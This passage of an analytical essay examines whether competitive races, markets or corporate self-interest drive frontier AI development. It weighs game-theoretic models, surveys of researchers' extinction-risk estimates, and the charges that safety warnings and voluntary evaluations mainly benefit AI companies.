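Here λ is the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for the firms as the changing risk they would face in a race, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, so both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when both race. The inequality compares the risk from racing with the extra growth from racing. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and 4% a year at the safe pace, the two firms would have a common interest in slowing down only if they put the risk of disaster at about 6% a year or more.

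Most people would want them to slow down well before that. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. So leaders' values should matter most when the risk is serious for everyone else but too small to worry shareholders. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a lead before its rival responds.

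There is a little evidence on how real people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. An unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it added to the player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

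Fernández Domingos and Han found no effect in the tests they had planned. People made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. People also seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind, but despite the paper's title, that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

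An opponent's last move predicted participants' behaviour better than their own attitude to risk did, which supports the structural view. But participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, so individual differences may have mattered too. And a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster caused by one AI company could hurt everybody.

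### Do companies create the race they cite?

The main objection is that AI companies help create the pressure they complain about. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how companies promote the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google also appealed to global competition. Anthropic, in its response, supported strengthening American dominance in AI and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Two years earlier, Amodei had told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

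Officials in Beijing talk similarly. In 2018 Xi Jinping called for China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 the government dropped a draft requirement for companies to get a licence before launching any generative AI service, although it kept strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is more circumstantial, because Beijing deliberates in private. Still, each government can cite the other as its reason to hurry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself provoke countermeasures that leave both less safe.

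Talk like this could start a race in the Stag Hunt without changing any of the payoffs. A company that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of being cautious will be cautious too. If a year of warnings about ruthless competitors lowers its estimate to 40%, it will race, and its rival will then have good reason to do the same.

Abiri also argues that winning the race isn't worth giving up oversight. He says that trade makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first adds more to security than careless development takes away. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The ranking is useful evidence, but a country can lose each lead within months and still stay ahead by releasing a better model each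 time.

He shows that companies use the race as an argument and benefit from doing so. It is much less clear that they caused the race. In 2017, years before American companies were lobbying about chatbots, China's government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Another version of the objection concerns who ends up in charge. People who expect advanced AI to end in disaster are unlikely to found a company to build it, and employees who come to expect this often leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Several of the leaders who remain also talk about catastrophe, but they presumably believe that the benefits justify the risk or that AI is safer in their hands than in a rival's.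 They will value winning a race more than most of the public would, so the payoffs that seem to trap them come partly from their own beliefs.

Someone who holds the structural view can accept nearly all of this. If companies and investors select optimists, the next chief executive will probably be an optimist too. And a company that helped to start a race can't end it by keeping quiet. Some critics say that talk of inevitable competition makes citizens feel they couldn't choose something else. Dafoe answers that reformers with a naive idea of what is possible will waste effort where the system fully counteracts it. In terms of the game, they should try to change the penalty for racing or how much the companies trust each other.

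Events in September 2026 partly tested this view. Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon voiced support. If these men's statements had been driving the race, a change in them should have eased it, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that acting on the agreement was harder. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). States also compete with one another, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He concludes that lasting restraint needs countries to verify one another's compliance. The episode fits the structural view, but it also fits a more cynical one, since a leader who wanted credit for caution without having to slow down might well endorse a slowdown that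 he did not expect to happen.

### Why sincere promises would erode

On this view, even sincere promises will weaken when rivals do not match them. The Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate only if the other does, illustrates this. A company might promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Keeping that promise is worth 3 to the company while its rival is cautious. If the rival then releases a similar model without the safeguards, keeping the promise is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 2. The company's leaders may honestly conclude that holding back no longer protects anyone. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in 2026 to explain changes to its own promises.

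The view also implies that companies will keep their promises while doing so is easy or while they have a comfortable lead, and will weaken them soon after a rival catches up or drops a similar promise. A company that foresees this may include an *escape clause*, which lets it relax the promise if, for example, a competitor does not match it. If a company with no close rival broke a promise that was hard to keep, competition would be a poor excuse, and it would be more natural to suspect that its leaders had never meant it.

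A company's attitude to binding rules is another clue. In the first game, both companies should vote for the penalty because it raises each one's payoff from 2 to 3. A developer that really feels trapped by competition should likewise welcome a law that restrains its rivals as much as itself. Support for a rule is imperfect evidence, because some rules mainly protect established firms from newcomers, and a selfish company would welcome those too. But if a company says its rivals prevent it from being careful, and then opposes a rule that would make them careful too, competition alone does not explain its behaviour.

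## The view that users, markets and discovery set the direction

Rivals can put pressure on an AI company only because its customers are free to leave. Some people therefore credit customers with most of AI's direction and discovery with much of the rest, since researchers can build only what turns out to work. In their view, companies try many things and the public keeps what it finds useful. They also think the public gets most of the benefit, so it has little reason to resent the few people who get rich.

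The history of invention partly supports this view. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival telephone designs at the American patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time even if one of the two men had never worked on them. But both had started out trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. Inventors' discoveries therefore depend partly on what others will pay them to work on.

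### Can anyone pick the right inventions?

In their book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a few leaders are steering AI towards replacing workers. Two hostile reviews argue the opposite. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote one, Noahpinion's *Book review*, and Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote the other.

Smith argues that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will help workers. The telegraph put couriers out of work and created jobs for operators, and it isn't obvious why the second effect should have been larger. Some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed.

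Economists may be no better at judging how a technology will affect jobs. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. Smith lists six later studies, including studies of Canadian companies, Spanish manufacturers and Japanese nursing homes, that mostly found more jobs where automation spread. Some of these compare individual companies, so they may miss jobs lost at rivals whose customers moved to the companies that bought robots. Even with that caveat, these studies would give little help to an official choosing between two research grants.

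Acemoglu and Johnson's answer, in a passage Smith quotes, is that a fall in labour's share of value added is the "telltale sign" of automation, and they propose subsidies for technologies that raise that share. But the sign appears only once a technology is in use, and Smith is asking about technologies that do not exist yet. They also concede that taxes on automation are "currently not practical", because it is hard to tell automation from other uses of digital technology. Barthold adds that although they say they don't want traditional industrial policy, they never explain why their predictions should be better than past planners'.

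Smith would rather leave inventors alone and change what happens afterwards, for example by taxing income from capital to subsidise wages. He points out that if entrepreneurs can foresee at all which inventions will need workers, a wage subsidy would encourage those inventions. So he allows that a government might influence the direction of technology, as long as it doesn't judge inventions one at a time.

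His boldest claim is that the book gives no evidence that a "menu of technologies" exists. As far as he can tell, it has no example of a union or government pushing a company to choose a different technology for the sake of workers. The unions Acemoglu and Johnson praise won training on machines that companies had already chosen. This is a real gap, but outside pressure has redirected research for purposes other than helping workers. AIDS activists won money for treatments, and governments subsidised solar power for decades until it was cheap. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that a digital technology's effect on wages is much harder to assess than an effect on the climate.

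If Smith is right about prediction, the leaders of AI companies can't foresee AI's effect on wages either, so they can hardly be steering towards low wages. They can still choose how fast to move and which abilities to train for.

### A selective history

Smith also accuses the book of choosing its cases badly. It lists artificial fertiliser among inventions that "brought nothing like shared prosperity", because Fritz Haber and other chemists used the same ideas to make weapons. By common estimates, nitrogen fertiliser keeps about half of humanity alive. The book also praises Henry Ford for a more cooperative relationship with his workers, although Ford hired thugs to attack union organisers.

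His better evidence comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom he quotes as calculating that British real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose by about 16%. If so, most workers did badly mainly because productivity grew slowly, and less because owners kept the gains. The handloom weavers' wages collapsed, but average wages can rise while one trade does badly, so the weavers would be a poor guide to how British workers in general fared.

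Smith also notes that wages soared in China while its garment workers were using descendants of the same textile machines. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept this, since they think institutions help determine who gains from a machine. But China had neither free elections nor independent unions, the institutions they credit with spreading the gains in Britain. Much of China's wage growth seems to have come from a huge export market instead.

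A review in City Journal complains that the book plays down the role of governments. The Egyptian army supervised forced labour on the Suez Canal, for example, and royal courts tied medieval peasants to their lords. This is a fair point about whom to blame, but lords backed by royal courts were still an elite. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Dr. Pangloss’s Panopticon* (2024), defends the book's account of power but leaves its authors to defend most of the history, and he concedes the point about Ford.

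### Whose preferences?

Barthold mainly accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of replacing other people's preferences with their own. They criticize technology leaders for thinking that ordinary people don't know what is good for them, yet they say that many internet users neglect their privacy because they don't understand how companies will use their data against them. Smith's *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, a later reply to Farrell, similarly argues that American consumers embraced the iPhone because they liked it, not because it won in "the marketplace of ideas."

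Farrell, drawing on the book, answers that people with money and connections are more likely to persuade others, and that success then brings them more of both. Acemoglu and Johnson want more groups to have a say, not to decide everything themselves. Farrell also cites research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu on American judges who attended free-market economics seminars at pleasant resorts, with right-wing foundations paying. The seminars changed the later decisions of those judges and of colleagues who worked with them. Smith accepts that the rich can buy influence, but he objects to counting every successful argument as power, because then nobody without power could ever convince anyone.

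The two sides are partly talking about different products. Barthold asks how developers could have created Airbnb, which the book praises, without also creating Kronos, the staff-scheduling software it condemns. Perhaps they couldn't have, but the person who buys an iPhone usually uses it, whereas employers bought Kronos and their staff had to work the schedules it produced.

City Journal quotes a similar example from the book, in which a company develops software to track the faces in a crowd. Acemoglu and Johnson want society to have a voice in whether the company builds and uses it. The review objects that a society shouldn't have a single agenda and does better when many people pursue their own. That is a good reason not to let a committee design phones, but it is less convincing for face tracking, because the people in the crowd are not customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

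### How much of the value companies keep

Even companies that choose the direction of a technology may keep little of its value. The best-known estimate comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which treats an innovation as a fall in production costs. Innovators keep part of the saving as extra profit, and the rest goes to other people, mostly through lower prices. Using data on the American non-farm economy from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) quotes a blunter version, in which society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

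The estimate combines the share of the gain that innovators kept at first, about 7%, with the rate at which their extra profit then shrank, about 20% a year. Suppose an innovation is worth 100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator gets 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second, about 4.5 in the third, and so on. At a discount rate of 9% a year, which makes later sums count for less, the total benefit is worth about 1,211 today and the innovator's profits about 26, or 2.2% of that total.

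This is an average over a whole economy, and a company with few competitors could keep much more. But the advantage from any AI ability seems to disappear very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report research by the institute Epoch AI on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reached the score, perhaps because the first company can charge a premium only until competitors arrive.

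Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, due to both economic forces and better technology. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the lowest price for a model comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Investors may have paid for some of this drop, since AI companies have run large losses.

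*Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. Mozilla puts the lag at about four months.

Businesses use open-weight models heavily. OpenRouter gives customers access to models from dozens of developers. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the service's tokens, the word fragments that models process, rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that their share was 56% in August on a similar service run by the company Vercel. These figures do not represent the whole market, and Lambert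 (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". They are also weak evidence of what people like, because software agents, which reread their own work many times, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November.

Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. So Nordhaus's finding probably applies to any fixed level of AI ability, which soon becomes cheap for everybody, but it may not apply to the companies at the frontier. They can keep charging a premium if they replace their best model before others match it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, but warn that cheap open models could be disastrous for such companies' profit margins. Revenue on that scale can pay for a lot of influence, even if it is a small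 share of AI's total value.

Open-weight models come from a small group of developers too. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Open-weight models lag only briefly behind the leading models, so a leading company can't keep an ability to itself for long, but their developers might not have taken the same direction without a leader to follow.

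A company that keeps only a small share of the value it creates can also choose a worse technology for society. Suppose automation would be worth 4 to society and tools that assist workers would be worth 12, but a company could keep 5% of the first and only 1% of the second. It would earn 0.20 from the automation and 0.12 from the tools, so it would build the automation. The public would get nearly all the value either way, but it would get 3.80 from the automation instead of 11.88 from the tools.

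### Use and consent

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. So many people would be unlikely to keep using AI if they found it useless, however heavily it was advertised.

But buyers can choose only among the products on sale. Someone who pays for ChatGPT may wish that OpenAI would spend two more years testing the next model, and no subscription offers that. Some of the fee may even help pay for that model.

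People also use some products because everyone else does. In experiments by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, described in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, American college students on average wanted payment to give up TikTok while others stayed on it, but would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. A student who uses AI only to keep up with classmates might likewise prefer that nobody used it, and usage figures could not reveal that preference.

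People who don't use AI can't influence companies by refusing to buy it. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that companies should have to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, which otherwise fall partly on people who may never have used it. Catastrophic risk also falls on people who don't use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a model's 100 million users would gain $10 from it, but that it brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The users gain $1 billion in total, and the expected cost is $5 billion. That cost is about 60 cents for each of the world's eight billion people, so every user gains more than they lose, even though the world as a whole loses.

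Smith wants elected governments to deal with AI's catastrophic risks, however popular the technology is. He predicts that public fear of AI will outweigh the industry's money, and that the government will probably end up partly nationalising the biggest companies.

Customers are also badly placed to enforce safety promises. They can see what a model costs and how well it works, but not how carefully the company tested it. Airline passengers who hear about a crash can make themselves safer by changing airlines, but a ChatGPT user who switches to Claude is just as exposed to an accident that affects everybody.

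## The view that safety promises serve the companies

Customers who can't check a company's testing mostly have to go by what the company tells them. Some critics think that its talk of danger and safety helps the company more than anybody else. They make four charges, often several at once:

1. Warnings about AI advertise how powerful the product is.
2. Talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.
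3. Safety rules keep smaller rivals out of the market.
4. Voluntary safety work keeps binding law away.

The critics have little else in common. Some are longtime opponents of big technology companies, while others are libertarians or conservatives who mainly distrust government. The conservative Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* treats the warnings of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, as a pitch for regulation.

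Each charge can be about motive or about effect. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the difference in 1983 with laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking on a Sunday is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the stores are shut. The bootleggers can profit even if the Baptists are sincere. In AI, one person can play both parts, since an executive may sincerely fear the technology and also be better off if the government restricts it.

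### Danger as advertising

A company that warns its model might wipe out humanity also implies that the model is extraordinarily capable. Investors may conclude that they could make a fortune, and newspapers repeat the warning for free. Brian Merchant, a journalist and longtime critic of the technology industry, argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that AI start-ups want people to be afraid of their products for this reason.

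The critics have a good example in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and the decision made headlines. Nine months later, OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

If leaders give these warnings mainly to advertise, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. But in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers tone it down for the press. He had heard colleagues at both OpenAI and Anthropic talk, but this is one man's account. Internal emails would be better evidence. The claim that the warnings are mainly advertising would look much stronger if executives laughed off the risk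 in those emails, and much weaker if they were as worried there as in their speeches.

Leaders' claims about what AI would soon be able to do have also been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Most AI experts expected too little, and the general public did worse. But accurate claims can still be good advertising, and a model can be as capable as its maker promised without being as dangerous as its maker warned.

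The warnings may not bring in customers at all. A bank wants reliable software, and a supplier who says it might lose control of its own product gives the bank a reason to wait. Meta and Nvidia have grown enormously without their leaders warning of extinction, so a company evidently doesn't need such warnings to grow. If the companies that warn the most attracted no more money or customers than similar companies that don't, the charge that warnings serve the companies would also fail as a claim about effect.

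### Extinction and present harms

Critics of the second kind say that speculation about the distant future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* puts it. Acemoglu holds a version of this view and finds talk of killer robots unhelpful.

A company could gain by drawing attention to the risk of machines taking over the world. Legislators have limited time, and hearings on that risk leave less of it for issues such as hiring software. Nobody can sue a company over a takeover that hasn't happened, whereas an artist whose work went into a model without permission can sue today.

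The events of one week in September 2026 partly fit the charge. Musk called the danger of AI "very significant" on a podcast. The same week, his company xAI again asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law that restricts the use of AI to make nude images of people without their consent, as Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* So Musk could support safety in general while fighting a rule that applied to his own product. But the images still received attention despite the debate about extinction. Minnesota had passed its law, xAI faced numerous lawsuits, and The New York Times had just published an investigation into child sexual abuse material on Musk's social network.

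The charge assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from others. Merchant doubts this, although he thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he argues that what the big technology companies are actually doing is bad enough, and that the fear may help the movement against them. Someone who comes to distrust an AI company because it might end the world may also want to hear about how it treats workers.

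Newspaper archives and legislative records could help settle whether the warnings of September 2026 distracted people from present harms. If those harms got as much attention after the warnings as before, the warnings can't have distracted many people. The charge about motive needs different evidence, such as executives regularly changing the subject to superintelligence when asked about copyright.

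### Rules that keep rivals out

The third charge is regulatory capture. A safety rule that cost every company $50 million a year to comply with would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is above $65 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. A rule could also shut out open-weight models without naming them. Developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would in effect ban open-weight releases.

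Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist who invested early in Facebook and later turned against it, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting something like this. In a television interview that Legum quotes, he said the two companies were "in a panic mode" because their opportunity was shrinking just before they planned to sell shares to the public. He thinks they hope to get the government "to ban the competing open source products". They had reason to panic, because American companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres while Chinese developers were offering many of the same abilities at a fraction of the price.

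Legum is also unimpressed by Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI models might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that the top companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", agree on common safety standards, and limit the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted government regulation. Legum calls these solutions "relatively toothless" and finds no substantive sign that Anthropic is holding back its own development.

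These two criticisms are hard to reconcile. Ineffective proposals wouldn't crush competitors, and evaluators with access to the top companies would burden those companies first. McNamee is guessing what the companies might ask for next, and Legum quotes no request from either company for a ban on open models. Records of their lobbying would be better evidence. Altman's behaviour also fits this theory poorly. On 11 September he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of everything that was happening with AI safety. If the warnings were meant to help sell shares, they did the opposite at OpenAI, although Altman may have had other reasons to wait.

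One version of the charge doesn't accuse anybody of lying. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, are pushing to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He thinks banning uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of the state of AI and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses. But he also thinks these people mean what they say, and describes many of them as animated by "an almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity.

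Petti objects to the effect of the rules, so the objection should be tested against the rules themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it seems unlikely to keep start-ups out. Anthropic supported it. The charge would not lead us to expect a company to back rules that bind only itself and its largest rivals. If a company instead backed a licence that every developer had to obtain, or a limit on open-weight models of any size, suspicion would be reasonable even if its leaders were sincere.

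AI companies also disagree about what rules they want, and some want lighter rules for open models than for closed ones. Yew and Judge (2025) recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, and that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought exceptions for open models in an earlier California bill. These requests served companies too, but they would have made it easier for small developers to use and build on open models.

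### Do the leaders mean it?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has covered AI risk for many years, calls the first three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His best evidence is about Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, on how to reduce the risk from it. The record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that the organisations developing AI could cooperate. He had no company of his own to promote on either occasion. Musk also called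 AI probably our biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman wrote something similar in early 2015, some months before they and others founded OpenAI.

So the warnings were not invented in 2026 to sell shares. But Amodei's record isn't evidence about everyone else in the industry, and one of Alexander's own stories suggests that leaders differed greatly. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO to avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In 2026 Brockman signed the White House safety accord for OpenAI.

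Even for Amodei, the record shows only that he believed in the danger before he had a financial interest in it. That interest may now influence which remedies he finds convincing. He has feared a race since 2017, but he could honestly conclude that the safest plan is for his own company to lead it.

Alexander points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as evidence that outsiders share the worry. They are two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023, and Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but that was true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google, where he had worked for about ten years. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and runs an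 AI company worth $3 billion.

Several former employees gave up or risked money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%.

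People who make sacrifices to say something usually believe it. But these people may all have got the belief from the same place, since many of them worked together and read the same authors. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees what appears to be a coordinated effort by people in these circles to publicise Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sees coordination on the opposite side, arguing that industry insiders and political groups have been spreading the story that the warnings are a "psyop" because they want AI left unregulated. Musk at first accused Coxon of taking part in a psyop, then more or less agreed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. Each side can point to opponents with something to gain, which is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on motives.

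Alexander is probably right that the plots would be poor strategy. A company that tells people its product might kill them can't be sure they will buy it or pass a convenient law. They might demand a ban or a government takeover instead. Carmakers don't advertise fast cars by warning that they will kill people. But companies sometimes follow foolish strategies, and a company can benefit from a rule that nobody there schemed to get.

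### What the researcher survey measured

Alexander's broadest evidence that outsiders are worried is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The survey asked people who had published at the main AI conferences what they expected from AI. Alexander says over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that it would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He adds that most were academics with no company affiliation.

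Given the question's wording, a researcher could answer 10% because she thinks machines might permanently take control from humans who remain alive and even comfortable. So the survey doesn't show that half the field sees a 10% chance that everybody will die.

AI Impacts has also used several versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the version without a time limit. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. Another version that year had a median of 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. "Over half" in 2024 may mean that opinion had shifted,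 or only that the figure comes from a version that draws higher answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The people who replied may also be unrepresentative. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 2,778 people, or 15%. If it contacted about as many people in 2024, the 1,580 replies would be a response rate of only about 9%.

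A low response rate matters a lot if worried people are keener to reply, but not much if the people who reply are like those who don't. Suppose that 100 out of 400 researchers are worried, and that 30% of them reply but only 10% of the others do. The survey gets 30 replies from each group, a 15% response rate, and half of its respondents are worried, although only a quarter of the researchers are. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, considered a gap of this size in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Adjusting for it would have cut the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance in 2023 from about 40% to about 20%.

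The real gap was probably smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about these effects gave the same median answer as the whole group, 5%. The medians for people in industry and in universities were both at least 5%, which supports Alexander's point more directly than the overall figure does.

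*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by contrast, reports a survey in which the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. The two surveys also measured different things, because someone can think a lot about smarter machines without learning the field's technical ideas.

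Company publicity probably doesn't explain the figures, because the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in the 2016 survey, when OpenAI was new and Anthropic didn't exist. A more recent survey supports the same conclusion. More than half of the AI researchers in it wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). However, AI Impacts itself warns that the researchers' forecasts are probably not very reliable.

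Alexander therefore has a strong case that the companies didn't make up the danger, and a reasonable one that several of their leaders believe in it. This answers the charges about motive well, but it is a much weaker reply to Petti, who accepts that the leaders are sincere and objects to the rules they want. Independent experts could share the companies' fears and still support a law that happened to destroy the companies' competitors.

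### Safety work in place of law

Alexander doesn't discuss the fourth charge, that voluntary safety work prevents binding laws. Yew and Judge develop it using an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing programs such as Napster had undermined copyright law. Wu distinguished two ways to reduce the burden of a law. *Avoidance* leaves the law in place and reduces its effect, for instance by making violations harder to detect or by doing much the same thing in a form the law does not cover. *Change* means altering the law itself, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can help with both.

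Their examples of avoidance include a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. The companies used encryption to match their records without showing each other the raw data. Many privacy laws apply only to data that identifies a person, so a company can argue that encrypted data falls outside them. The encryption protects customers' details, but it also lets Google learn more about what they buy.

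The most important example for change is the *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Companies use evaluations in *if-then commitments*, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. Safety frameworks consist largely of these commitments.

Yew and Judge observe that companies present evaluations as rigorous in their own frameworks, but stress that the science is "nascent", or very new, when governments consider rules. Anthropic writes that evaluations provide "strong evidence" of a model's skill, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". Yet in 2024, Amodei called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when writing about California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In 2023, OpenAI told the American government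 that it should help evaluation methods mature.

Companies then help pay for the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to a fund for independent work on AI safety, and Meta has given grants to university researchers who design evaluations. The research makes the tests more respectable, which makes it easier to argue that voluntary frameworks are enough. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, when firefighters burn a strip of land in advance so that a larger fire has no fuel there. They also mention credit rating agencies, which had reason to give good ratings because the banks that issued the bonds paid them.

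These critics leave open whether the techniques work. An evaluation might catch a dangerous model and also give a lobbyist a reason to ask for delay, even if the scientist who designed it cares only about safety. So evidence of sincerity, however good, can't answer the fourth charge.

Other scholars have described similar tactics. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that, after a string of scandals, technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to steer governments towards self-regulation. Stephen Casper and colleagues compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to tobacco companies' demands for more research, which the companies used to delay regulation.

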